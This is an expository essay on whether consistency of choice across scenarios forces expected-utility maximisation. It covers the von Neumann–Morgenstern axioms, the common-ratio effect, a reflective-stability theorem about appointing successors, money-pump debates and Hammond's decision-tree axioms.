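# When consistency across scenarios forces expected-utility choice

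## Lotteries, scenarios and the axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice between risky options. In this theory, each possible outcome has a number, called its utility, and a rational agent chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Economists use the theory to model investors and insurance buyers, but since the early 1950s they and philosophers have argued over whether rationality requires it. Some argue that consistency alone is enough. On their view, if an agent's choices fit together from one situation to the next, and it would choose the same way before learning which situation has come up, then it must be maximising expected utility. Critics reply that each such argument contains an assumption that a sensible agent could reject.

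In the seventeenth century, Pascal and Fermat valued a gamble at its average payoff in money. In 1728, Nicholas Bernoulli posed a game that challenges this rule. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Every possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that people instead average a quantity, now called utility, that grows more slowly as wealth increases. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, calculates that the game is worth about $9 to someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility.

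### Outcomes, lotteries and scenarios

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. For example, if the three outcomes are that the agent gets nothing, $3,000 or $4,000, and we list their probabilities in that order, then $3,000 for sure is the lottery A = (0, 1, 0), and an 80% chance of $4,000 is B = (0.2, 0, 0.8).

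A mixture of two lotteries p and q is the lottery αp + (1−α)q, which gives p with probability α and q otherwise. For example, the even mixture of A and B is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Someone who holds a mixture faces two chance events, one that determines whether she gets p or q and one that determines the outcome. The notation gives only the final probability of each outcome. Reduction is the assumption that nothing else about the two stages matters. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists reduction as an axiom of expected utility, alongside the usual four.

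A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action open to the agent. A choice rule assigns to each scenario a probability distribution over its actions. In the scenario (A, B), one rule might assign probability 1 to the first action. Another might assign it probability 0.7, which gives the agent the lottery 0.7A + 0.3B = (0.06, 0.7, 0.24).

Often an agent does not know which scenario is coming. Suppose a fair coin decides between (A, B) and a second scenario (C, D), where C is a 25% chance of $3,000 and D is a 20% chance of $4,000. A policy is a specification, made in advance, of what to do in each scenario that may arise. Without randomising there are four policies here, and each of them amounts to a lottery:

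| Choice from (A, B) | Choice from (C, D) | Chance of nothing | Chance of $3,000 | Chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| A | D | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| B | C | 47.5% | 12.5% | 40% |
| B | D | 50% | 0% | 50% |

So choosing a policy is itself a scenario, with four actions. An agent can apply its choice rule to each of the two small scenarios separately, and can also use it to pick a row of the table. Much of the dispute over expected utility is about whether the two results have to agree, and what is wrong with an agent if they do not.

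### The theorem and its four axioms

The classical route to expected utility starts from preferences instead of scenarios. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s, in their work on the theory of games. In its modern form it concerns an agent who compares lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent.
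- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q for the agent, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.
- Independence: the agent prefers p to q exactly when it prefers αp + (1−α)r to αq + (1−α)r, for every r and every α above 0 and up to 1.

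An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent prefers p to q exactly when p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) is greater than q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ). The standard proof uses only part of independence. As Gustafsson notes, it is enough that a preference for p over q carries over to their mixtures with r.

The proof goes roughly like this. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst. If the agent is indifferent between them, it is indifferent among everything, and a constant u represents its preferences. Otherwise it prefers b to w, and independence implies that a larger chance of b, with w otherwise, is better than a smaller one. The other three axioms then guarantee that each outcome x has exactly one probability u(x) at which the agent is indifferent between x for sure and a u(x) chance of b with w otherwise. We can then replace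 every outcome in a lottery p with its equivalent gamble between b and w. Independence makes the agent indifferent to these replacements. By reduction, the result is a single gamble between b and w, in which the chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). A larger chance of b is better, so the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

If nothing has a utility of 0 and $4,000 has a utility of 1, someone who is indifferent between $3,000 for sure and a 90% chance of $4,000 therefore has a utility of 0.9 for $3,000. Her expected utility is 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.225 for C and 0.2 for D, so she has to prefer A to B and C to D.

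We chose the values 0 and 1 for convenience. Preferences determine u only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. If u represents them, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. We can therefore meaningfully say that the step in utility from nothing to $3,000 is nine times the step from $3,000 to $4,000, but not that $4,000 has twice the utility of something else, since a different zero would change that ratio.

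Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book made the theorem famous, but even its third edition, of 1953, does not list independence among the axioms. Fishburn and Wakker explain why in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed classes of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent, rather than individual lotteries, and drew a comparison with physical quantities such as mass. Adding masses makes sense only because swapping an object for another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged, which is a well-established fact. The corresponding assumption for lotteries is that the agent is indifferent when p is swapped, within a mixture, for some p′ to which the agent is indifferent. This is a form of independence, and their notation assumed it without stating it. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence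 in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and two years later Edmond Malinvaud explained how the original theory had contained the condition.

### Why the indifference curves are straight and parallel

With three outcomes, a lottery has only two free probabilities, so a flat diagram can show every lottery. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best. The middle outcome gets the remaining probability. The lotteries fill a right-angled triangle, and the corner where the axes meet represents getting the middle outcome for certain. A move up or to the left is an improvement because it shifts probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent is indifferent between.

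Suppose the agent is indifferent between p and q. Mix each of them with q. By independence the agent is indifferent between αp + (1−α)q and αq + (1−α)q, and the latter is just q. Every point on the line segment from p to q is therefore as good as q, which makes the curve straight. (Straightness needs only betweenness, a weaker condition on which a mixture ranks between its ingredients.)

If p and q are each mixed with a third lottery r, the agent must be indifferent between αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r. These two points differ by α(p − q), so the segment between them is parallel to the segment from p to q, but shorter. Every point inside the triangle can be written as αp + (1−α)r for some r and α, so the indifference curve through it is parallel to the one through p and q.

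The slope of these lines is the utility step from the worst outcome to the middle one, divided by the step from the middle outcome to the best. For the person with a utility of 0.9 for $3,000, it is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A steeper slope means more aversion to risk. Machina points out that the slope of a single line determines an expected-utility maximiser's preferences over the entire triangle, and this makes the theory easy to test.

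### The common-ratio case

Many people choose A, the sure $3,000, over B, but also choose D, the 20% chance of $4,000, over C, the 25% chance of $3,000. A lecture slide on these two decisions is titled *Violation of Substitution*. Substitution is another name for independence.

To see the violation, write Z for getting nothing for sure. A quarter of a sure $3,000 is a 25% chance of it, and a quarter of an 80% chance is a 20% chance. So

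C = ¼A + ¾Z and D = ¼B + ¾Z.

With α = ¼ and r = Z, the axiom implies that an agent prefers C to D exactly when it prefers A to B. Someone who chooses A over B and D over C, and prefers what she chooses, violates the axiom.

No assignment of utilities makes both of her preferences consistent with expected utility. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $4,000 has a utility of 1, and $3,000 has a utility of v. Preferring A to B requires v to be greater than 0.8. Preferring D to C requires 0.25v to be less than 0.2, so v must be less than 0.8. Economists usually account for caution about money by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. That doesn't help here, because no value of v meets both conditions.

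The triangle shows the same thing, since the lines from A to B and from C to D both have slope 4. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C has indifference curves that are steeper than 4 near A and B and flatter than 4 near C and D, so her curves fan out. Machina calls this pattern of preferences the common ratio effect, traces it to a 1953 example by the French economist Maurice Allais, and reports a systematic tendency towards it in experiments.

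The popular pair of choices, A and D, is one row in the table of policies. That row has exactly the same final probabilities as a lottery that gives the A-and-C row with probability 0.8 and the B-and-D row with probability 0.2. Its expected utility is therefore a weighted average of theirs, for any u. An expected-utility maximiser can be indifferent among the three rows, but it can never rank A-and-D above both of the others.

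The best-known argument that a person who picks A and D has made a mistake uses a draw that gives her nothing three times in four and otherwise gives her A or B, whichever she chose beforehand. Choosing A gives the same final probabilities as C, and choosing B gives the same as D. Her choice matters only if the draw goes well, and in that case she prefers A to B, so she should choose A beforehand. Paul Samuelson, who had been reluctant to accept the axiom before 1950, came to accept it through a related idea, quoted by Fishburn and Wakker, that the branches of a lottery are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but two branches of a lottery never both happen, so neither can affect the value of the other.

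The person can defend her choices. A guarantees that she gets something, which to her is worth accepting a smaller prize. Between C and D, she will most likely get nothing either way, so she may as well try for the larger sum. How much risk someone will accept in one branch may depend on what she could have received in the other. The argument from the draw assumes that it should not, so the argument is only as convincing as that assumption.

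### Three conditions with one name

Several of the conditions at issue go by the name "consequentialism", and they are not equivalent.

Choice is outcome-based if it depends only on the ordered list of lotteries on offer. The online essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* uses the term in this sense. The condition is very weak, since a rule that always takes the first action satisfies it, as does a rule that picks an action uniformly at random.

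Separability is a condition on decision trees, which represent problems with several choices in sequence. It holds when choice at a point in the tree depends only on what can still happen from there. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, counts this forward-looking character among the fundamental consequentialist assumptions of decision theory. Someone facing the earlier draw, which ends with nothing three times in four, might compare whole plans by their final probabilities and settle on the plan equivalent to D. If she survives the draw, she then takes B because that was her plan, although she would take A if she faced the same choice without the draw. Her choice of plan depends only on the lotteries on offer, but she still violates separability because a risk that is now past affects what she does.

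Clone invariance requires that duplicating an action changes nothing except how its probability is split among the copies. The uniformly random rule violates this because it chooses A with probability 1/2 from (A, B) but 2/3 from (A, A, B), although the second copy of A gives the agent no new possibilities.

These three conditions are distinct from ethical consequentialism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best consequences. They don't specify which consequences are good or require the agent to care about any. Someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise, however much good would come of it, can satisfy all three if the description of an outcome includes whether she kept her word.

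### Assuming an ordering and deriving one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a preference ordering as the ordering of options that arises from the agent's preference between any two of them. The theorem takes a relation of this kind as given and shows that, if it obeys the axioms, it can be represented as ranking options by expected utility. Applying this result to behaviour requires the further premise that the agent always chooses a most preferred option. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states this premise explicitly.

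*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* objects to starting from preferences. An agent might choose lottery A over B, B over C, and C over A. An agent can behave this way, even if it looks stupid, and it is not obvious why an agent must have preferences. The usual reply is that a trader could lead such an agent around the cycle and collect a small payment on the way. The essay answers that the agent may not care about money. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Gustafsson allows the payment to be a loss of anything the agent does care about. But his version still assumes that the agent already prefers some things to others.

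The alternative is to start with a choice rule and ask what ordering, if any, its choices follow. We can try to define preferences from the two-action scenarios, counting p as at least as good as q if the rule sometimes picks p when only p and q are available. Completeness then holds automatically, because the rule always picks something. But this doesn't show that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries. An agent that tosses a coin between p and q may be indifferent or may be unable to compare them, and its choices look the same either way. The other axioms require further conditions on the rule. The rule that always picks the first action picks A from (A, B) and B from (B, A), so the only ordering of lotteries its choices follow is the trivial one in which they all tie.

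A rule can also rank lotteries in a well-defined order without maximising expected utility. The essay mentions a rule that gives each outcome a number and picks the action whose expected value is closest to 12. The corresponding preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, but they violate independence. A lottery with expected value 12 ranks above one with expected value 20. If each is mixed evenly with a lottery of expected value 4, the mixtures have expected values 8 and 12, so the second now ranks higher.

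An argument that starts from choices must therefore show both that an ordering exists and that it obeys independence. Herman Rubin stated a version of the independence axiom in a 1949 working paper. Fishburn and Wakker record that nearly forty years later he reformulated it for choice functions instead of preference relations.

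## The case from choice rules that would choose themselves

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* works with choice rules throughout. Its guiding assumption is that agents, "if given the choice, choose to behave like they do behave". An agent who violates this assumption would, if she could appoint someone to act in her place, appoint someone who acts differently from her. The paper formalises the assumption as two axioms and proves that any agent who satisfies both maximises expected utility.

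### A leader who appoints a successor

Under one axiom, outcome-based choice, the ordered list of lotteries alone determines the agent's probability distribution over actions. The essay assumes that the set of outcomes is finite and that every scenario has the same number of actions, at least two. Actions are identified only by their position in the list.

The other axiom is reflective stability. Imagine that the leader of an organisation is about to retire and must choose a successor from a list of candidates. Events then unfold like this:

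1. The leader chooses a candidate, possibly at random.
2. Chance selects a scenario, with probabilities that do not depend on the leader's choice.
3. The successor chooses an action in that scenario, possibly at random.
4. The lottery for that action determines the outcome.

Each candidate acts in a fixed way in each scenario, so a candidate is in effect a policy. Averaging the lotteries that a candidate would bring about, weighted by the probabilities of the scenarios, gives one overall lottery for that candidate. The leader therefore faces an ordinary scenario in which the actions are appointments, and the same choice rule applies to it.

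Call a candidate valid if, in every scenario, the candidate would bring about the same lottery as the leader would. A valid candidate need not choose the same actions as the leader, because two different actions may carry the same lottery, and then it hardly matters which one a successor takes. The list may not include a valid candidate, but whenever it does, the reflective stability axiom requires the leader's choice to produce the same overall lottery as appointing a valid candidate would. This must hold for every list of candidates, every set of scenarios and every assignment of probabilities to those scenarios.

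### The common-ratio case as a choice of policy

The person in the earlier example chooses A, $3,000 for sure, over B, an 80% chance of $4,000, but chooses D, a 20% chance of $4,000, over C, a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose she is retiring and there are two candidates to succeed her, one who would choose A over B and one who would choose B over A. There is a 25% chance that her successor will face the choice between A and B. Otherwise the successor gets nothing, whatever he does.

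As with the earlier draw, appointing the candidate who takes A amounts to C, and appointing the one who takes B amounts to D. She picks D from (C, D), so she appoints the candidate who takes B. But if she had stayed on and the choice had come up, she would have taken A, so she has passed over the candidate who would have acted as she would.

The same reasoning works for any lotteries. Suppose a rule picks p from (p, q), and this choice arises with probability α, with a fixed lottery r otherwise. The two candidate rules, one picking p and the other q, amount to the lotteries αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r, and stability requires the original rule to pick the first. This is independence, stated for choices instead of preferences.

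The older argument from the draw concluded that an agent should choose beforehand what she would choose afterwards. Reflective stability assumes that conclusion as an axiom, so anyone who rejected the older argument can reject the axiom for the same reason. The theorem's result is much stronger than independence alone, because an agent who accepts the axiom also gets an ordering of lotteries.

### The proof

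For any scenario, let L be the lottery that the rule brings about. Since the agent can randomise, it could have brought about any mixture of the lotteries on the list. A difference vector is any nonzero d for which L + d is one of these mixtures. It points from the lottery the agent got to another it could have had.

The first step shows that a difference vector in one scenario never points in exactly the opposite direction to a difference vector in another. The common-ratio choices break this rule. From (A, B) the person gets A, so B − A is a difference vector. From (C, D) she gets D, so C − D is one too, and it equals −¼(B − A). Comparing two lists of candidates shows why this is a problem. The two scenarios are equally likely in both.

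| | Scenarios (A, B) and (C, D) | Scenarios (A, B) and (C, C) | Overall chances of nothing, $3,000 and $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | takes A, then D | takes A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼, then C | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| Second candidate | takes A, then C | takes A, then C | 37.5%, 62.5%, 0% |
| Valid candidate | first | second | |

Here "then" only separates the two scenarios, since a successor faces just one of them. The leader sees the same two overall lotteries in the same order in both cases. Stability requires her to choose the first lottery in one case and the second in the other, but outcome-based choice requires the same response to the same list, so she can't satisfy both.

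The general argument has the same form. Suppose the rule brings about L₁ where it could have had L₁ + d, and L₂ where it could have had L₂ − d. If the two scenarios are equally likely, a valid candidate gives ½L₁ + ½L₂, and a rival differing only in the second scenario gives ½L₁ + ½(L₂ − d). Now suppose the second scenario is replaced with one in which every action leads to L₂ − d. A valid candidate then gives ½L₁ + ½(L₂ − d), and a rival bringing about L₁ + d in the first scenario gives ½L₁ + ½L₂. The two lists are the same after reordering, but the required choice is ½L₁ + ½L₂ in the first case and ½L₁ + ½(L₂ − d) in the second. If two difference vectors point in opposite directions but have unequal lengths, randomising can shorten the longer one to match the other.

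The agent can therefore never bring about a genuine mixture of two different lotteries, because from the midpoint between p and q it could move towards either, and those directions are opposite. The axioms permit randomising at every stage, but the theorem allows it only among actions that yield the same lottery.

The second step is to show that the difference vectors form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also a difference vector. Suppose d₁ is a difference vector in one scenario and d₂ in another, and the scenarios have probabilities λ and 1−λ. A valid candidate gives the lottery λL₁ + (1−λ)L₂. A rival that shifts the result by d₁ in the first scenario and d₂ in the second gives a lottery that differs from the valid candidate's by λd₁ + (1−λ)d₂. The leader must bring about the valid candidate's lottery but could have brought about the rival's instead, so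 this average is a difference vector in the leader's own scenario. It can't be zero, because d₁ and d₂ would then point in opposite directions.

This already rules out cycles. Suppose an agent picks p over q, q over r, and r over p. Then q − p and r − q are difference vectors, and so is their average, ½(r − p). But p − r is also a difference vector, and it points the opposite way. The argument no longer needs a trader who charges the agent to go around the cycle, or the assumption that the agent minds paying.

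The third step finds the utilities. The set of all difference vectors and the set of their reverses are both convex, and by the first step they don't overlap. By the hyperplane separation theorem, two such sets in a space with finitely many dimensions have a flat boundary between them. In the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes, this boundary is a line. Any difference vector can shrink towards zero and remain a difference vector, so both sets come arbitrarily close to zero, and the boundary has to pass through zero.

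Let u be a vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing to the side with the reverses. No difference vector points to that side, so no lottery the agent could have had scores higher along u than the one it got. The score of a lottery p along u is p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ, which is p's expected utility if we read the components of u as the utilities of the outcomes.

The direction of u is unique. The probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, so the components of the difference between two lotteries sum to 0, and we can choose u so that its components do too. Suppose two different vectors of this kind, u and v, both of length 1, each described the agent's choices. If p is a lottery that gives every outcome some chance, we can offer the agent p + ku and p + kv, with k positive and small enough that both are lotteries. Maximising along u requires the agent to take p + ku, but maximising along v requires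 p + kv, and it can't take both. For the person in the earlier example with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, u is roughly (−0.81, 0.34, 0.47). The steps between these numbers are in the same 9 to 1 ratio as the steps between the utilities. The essay concludes that the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit comes from how we write utilities down, since the behaviour itself determines only a direction.

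### Ties

When two lotteries have the same expected utility, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser may choose either, but a reflectively stable agent has less freedom. Suppose $3,000 has a utility of 0.8, so that A ties with B and C ties with D. The first step of the proof still rules out taking A from one pair and D from the other, or tossing a coin. The agent must always break these ties in the same direction, by taking either A and C or B and D.

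With more outcomes, the tied lotteries can fill a plane or a larger space. Applying the separation argument again within that space produces a second utility function, which decides between lotteries that tie on the first. If ties remain, a third function decides between those, and so on. With n outcomes there are n−1 of these functions, at right angles to one another, and together they leave no ties between different lotteries. Such an ordering is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters agree.

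By the theorem, therefore, an outcome-based rule is reflectively stable, for any number of scenarios, if and only if it maximises expected utility and settles ties in this way. For the "if" direction, a valid candidate maximises the first utility in every scenario, so it also maximises the average across scenarios. If a rival does equally well on average, the two must tie in every scenario that has a positive probability, and the comparison moves to the second utility. If they tie on all n−1 utilities, their overall lotteries are identical. Appointing a candidate at random can't help either, because it has the same effect as appointing one candidate who randomises.

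The proof covers only finite sets of outcomes, because the separation theorem it uses can fail in infinitely many dimensions.

### Testing the odd rules

The essay names several strange rules that satisfy outcome-based choice. Each of them fails stability, and it is easy to see how.

A rule that always takes the first action listed takes A from (A, B). A leader who follows this rule might have to appoint a successor who is certain to face (A, B). If a candidate who would take B is listed ahead of one who would take A, the leader appoints the first candidate and gets B rather than A.

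The rule that picks the action with expected value closest to 12 fails because it violates independence. Suppose there is a 50% chance of facing a choice between actions worth 12 and 20, and otherwise the outcome is worth 4 regardless. A leader who uses the rule would take 12 herself, but she appoints the candidate who would take 20, because that policy has an expected value of 12. This happens because the target is in the middle of the range of possible values. If no outcome were worth more than 12, being closest to 12 would mean having the highest expected value, and the rule would be stable with proper tie-breaking.

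The uniformly random rule fails, even though an agent who picks at random could be described as an expected-utility maximiser who gives every outcome the same utility. Suppose the successor is certain to face (A, B), and the candidates are one who tosses a coin and one who always takes B. The leader tosses a coin to choose between them, so A results a quarter of the time, whereas a valid candidate would have got A half the time. The proof excludes constant utility in general, because equal components that sum to zero must all be zero, and a vector of zeros has no direction.

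Still, an agent who really didn't care wouldn't mind getting A less often. Under the axiom, any change in the overall lottery is a failure, even one to which the agent is indifferent. A weaker axiom could require only that the leader consider the result equally good, but that would bring back the preference ordering that the essay was meant to do without.

In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky considers agents that can build a successor or rewrite their own code. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough, will approve of building another satisficer. But it may also approve of building a maximiser, since a maximiser's results will be good enough too. Yudkowsky calls the satisficer reflectively consistent, because it approves of its own kind, but not reflectively stable, because it doesn't insist that its successor be a satisficer too.

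The theorem depends on the more demanding property. If an agent only had to be willing to appoint someone like itself, the random rule would pass, since it gives every candidate a chance. The rule that aims for 12 would still fail, and so would the common-ratio chooser if she strictly prefers D to C. The weaker requirement therefore still supports independence but no longer rules out indifference.

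### Comparison with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

If we define preference by which of two actions the rule picks, the two axioms together imply completeness, transitivity and independence. Completeness holds in an unusually strong form, because the agent is never indifferent between two different lotteries. It always takes the same one, whatever their order in the list.

Continuity fails whenever there are at least three outcomes. For example, the agent who gives $3,000 a utility of 0.8 and settles ties in favour of A over B ranks $4,000 for sure above A, and A above B. Continuity requires some mixture of $4,000 and B to be worse than A. But B ties with A on the first utility, so adding any chance of a sure $4,000, however small, makes the mixture better than A.

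The two theorems therefore describe different agents. Someone can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but fail reflective stability because she takes whichever action comes first when she is indifferent. A reflectively stable agent always maximises an ordinary expected utility, but it also has lower-ranking utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't allow. The difference matters little in practice, since exact ties are rare. It matters if the stability theorem is supposed to show that rational agents can't be indifferent, because only the strict reading of stability supports that conclusion.

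### Whether instability is a fault

Stability matters, according to the essay, because organisations whose leaders appoint like-minded successors keep behaving the same way, while others change. We should therefore expect the behaviour of stable organisations to last, but it doesn't follow that a leader who wants a different kind of successor has made a mistake. An organisation might also change once and then stay stable, as when the common-ratio chooser appoints someone who always maximises expected value.

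The essay suggests that thinking has a structure similar to choosing a successor, which people rarely do. A person settles on a plan, learns something about her situation, and combines the two to choose an action. Picking a plan is then like picking the agent who will act on what she learns. The essay also raises doubts about this comparison. For example, people don't survey all their possible plans before forming one, and they have to work out the lotteries for themselves. Thinking can also improve their predictions, so the probabilities of what they observe may depend on the thought they choose.

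The theorem also doesn't show that an unstable agent loses anything. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that the results usually cited in favour of expected utility have the same gap. None of them states that an agent who can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are strategies that some alternative beats in at least one respect and matches or beats in every other. The theorem here shows that the violator would appoint someone unlike herself, but we need another argument to show that this leaves her worse off.

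### Paying for both choices

One example comes from a debate among commenters on a forum post. In that post, *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong (2015) proposes that an agent list every policy open to it and choose the one with the best median result. Unlike an average, a median is hardly affected by a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The median payoff of Nicholas Bernoulli's coin game, for instance, is at most $2. Armstrong acknowledges that choosing by the median violates independence, but replies that independence doesn't apply to an agent whose only choice is which policy to follow.

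In his example, each car trip without a seatbelt carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and buckling up is a trivial nuisance. For a single trip, or even 400,000 of them, the chance of dying is below one half. The median result of never buckling up is therefore survival with no nuisance, so under the rule a person should never buckle up. Now suppose she will face a million choices with the same risk, including whether to look before crossing the road. If she never takes precautions, she has about a 63% chance of dying. The policy with the best median result is then to take precautions in about 307,000 cases, just enough to bring the risk below one half. The rule isn't reflectively stable, because the policy it favors includes precautions that it would rule out if each choice came up alone.

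Armstrong argues that as decisions of similar size accumulate, the median and the mean tend to get closer, so an agent that maximises the median would often act much like an expected-utility maximiser. The commenter AlexMennen objected that such an agent would still see no value in insuring a house, because losing the house leaves the agent in the worse half of its possible futures with or without the insurance money.

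AlexMennen also argued that violating independence wastes money even when an agent makes only one decision in its life. Suppose an agent would pay to get x instead of y. In a second scenario, where its choice takes effect only half the time and it otherwise gets z, it would pay to choose y instead of x. If the second scenario is twice as likely as the first, then before the agent knows which one it faces, it has a one-third chance each of x, y and z. If it made the opposite choice in both scenarios, it would have the same chances without paying.

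The common-ratio choices have the same flaw. Suppose the choice between A and B comes up with probability 20% and the choice between C and D with probability 80%. Taking A and D then gives the same odds as taking B and C: a 64% chance of nothing, a 20% chance of $3,000 and a 16% chance of $4,000. Someone who would pay a dollar to get A instead of B, and a dollar to get D instead of C, is certain to lose a dollar without improving their odds.

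Another commenter, Houshalter, replied that an agent who chooses a policy once can't be exploited and always makes the same decision given the same information. AlexMennen answered that an agent can be inconsistent between possible worlds even if it never contradicts itself within one, and that several decisions can always be combined into a single choice of policy anyway.

Houshalter is right that an agent who chooses whole policies would keep its dollar, because paying for A and D gives it the same chances as taking B and C for free. But any policy other than A-and-D takes B over A or C over D, which the agent wouldn't do if it faced that scenario alone. The agent avoids the loss because it doesn't apply its rule to each scenario separately, and it has to keep to its policy once a scenario arises. AlexMennen's example therefore shows that an agent who violates independence in each scenario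 separately can pay and gain nothing, but not that an agent must be reflectively stable to avoid paying.

Armstrong gives two reasons someone might want independence: what happens in one branch seems irrelevant to another, and violating independence lets others take one's money. He considers the second more important, but thinks that choosing policies almost entirely removes that reason. If he is right, the case for reflective stability has to rest on the first reason, which the common-ratio chooser disputes.

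## The case from decision trees

Armstrong's reply assumes that an agent picks a policy once and then has to keep to it, but agents can often choose again along the way. The decision tree for such a problem branches at decision nodes, where the agent chooses a move, and at chance nodes, where a random event with known probabilities determines what comes next. Every path ends in an outcome. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that if an agent's choices are consistent across all finite trees, they follow a complete and transitive ordering of lotteries that satisfies independence. Like the theorem about appointing successors, Hammond's starts from behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent has preferences.

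### Hammond's axioms

The theorem concerns a rule that specifies which moves are acceptable at each decision node. The rule may accept several moves at the same node, and it assigns no probabilities to them. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, restates the 1988 axioms:

- The rule accepts at least one move at every decision node of every finite tree in which all chance branches have positive probability.
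- The rule accepts the same moves at a node as it would if the tree began there.
- The lotteries that the agent may end up with depend only on which lotteries the tree makes feasible.

Hammond's name for the second axiom is dynamic consistency, but the condition is separability.

He calls the third axiom consequentialism. It combines outcome-based choice with reduction, because two trees with different stages count as the same problem if they offer the same final probabilities. It is also stricter than outcome-based choice, since choice can depend only on the set of available lotteries, and a set has no order and no duplicates. A rule that always takes the first action listed therefore violates the axiom, and adding a second copy of an action can't change which lotteries are acceptable.

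The third axiom implies dynamic consistency in the usual sense, which means that the agent later carries out the plan it ranked best earlier. For any tree, a simpler tree offers all the same feasible lotteries at a single decision node. Because the two trees have the same feasible set, choosing move by move must lead to the same lotteries as choosing a whole plan at the start.

To find the feasible lotteries, we work backwards from the ends of the tree. At a decision node, a lottery is feasible if it is feasible on at least one branch. At a chance node, we take every combination of one feasible lottery from each branch and average the lotteries in each combination, weighted by the probabilities of the branches. If a fair coin leads either to a choice between A and B or to a choice between C and D, this gives the four rows of the earlier table of policies. We find the acceptable lotteries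 in the same way, except that at each decision node we follow only the acceptable moves.

### Why the choices follow an ordering

Suppose an agent takes p when offered p and q, q when offered q and r, and r when offered r and p. When offered all three, she must accept at least one, say p. Now let her choose in two stages. She first either takes q or moves on to a choice between p and r. The feasible lotteries are still p, q and r, so p must still be acceptable. But she can reach p only through the second choice, and by separability she chooses there as she would if offered only p and r, so she takes r. So p isn't acceptable after all. The same argument excludes q and r, if we put each of them in the second choice with the lottery she takes over it. She then has nothing left to accept, which violates the first axiom.

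The general proof uses the same kind of tree. A lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q if p is acceptable when only p and q are on offer. Let S be a finite set of lotteries that includes p and q. In the tree for S, one branch leads to a second choice between p and q, and each of the other branches leads to one of the remaining lotteries.

1. If p is acceptable from S, the agent may move to the second choice and take p there. By separability, p is at least as good as q.
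2. If p is acceptable from S and q is at least as good as p, then q is acceptable from S too, because the agent may move to the second choice and take q.

To show transitivity, suppose p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r. The agent must accept at least one option from the set of all three. If r is acceptable, then so is q, by the second fact, and if q is acceptable, then so is p, by the same fact. So p is acceptable in every case, and by the first fact it is at least as good as r. The ranking is complete because the agent must accept something from every pair. The same two facts imply that from any larger set she accepts exactly the highest-ranked options.

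The theorem also excludes one common form of incomparability. Someone may be torn between a teaching job and a nursing job, and still be torn if the teaching job paid $500 more, even though she prefers the better-paid teaching job to the original. Offered all three at once, she would presumably accept either the better-paid teaching job or nursing. Now suppose she must first either take the better-paid teaching job or move on to a choice between the other two. She may move on because nursing is acceptable, but the original teaching job is then acceptable too, so she may end up with $500 less for the same work. Which results are acceptable therefore depends on the shape of the tree.

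Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026) is a forum post that summarises the theorem. A commenter objects that the theorem shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as complete, and that whether she should have complete preferences when she compares her options is a different question. The objection is right about attitudes, because the person in the example could satisfy the axioms by always acting as if nursing were better, while remaining as torn as before. But her behaviour does have to change, because the axioms forbid her to treat both jobs as acceptable before the raise and also after it.

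### Why independence follows

The tree for independence generalizes the earlier draw. With probability α the agent reaches a choice between p and q, and otherwise she gets r. The feasible lotteries are αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r. By separability, she accepts p at the decision node exactly when she would accept it in a free-standing choice between p and q. By the third axiom, she may end up with αp + (1−α)r exactly when she would accept it in a direct choice between the two mixtures. So p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r.

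In the first tree, the common-ratio chooser has a one-in-four chance of reaching a choice between A, a sure $3,000, and B, an 80% chance of $4,000. Under separability, she takes A at that point, so overall she gets C, a 25% chance of $3,000. But when she is offered C and D directly, she takes D, a 20% chance of $4,000. The two trees offer the same lotteries, but she chooses a different one in each.

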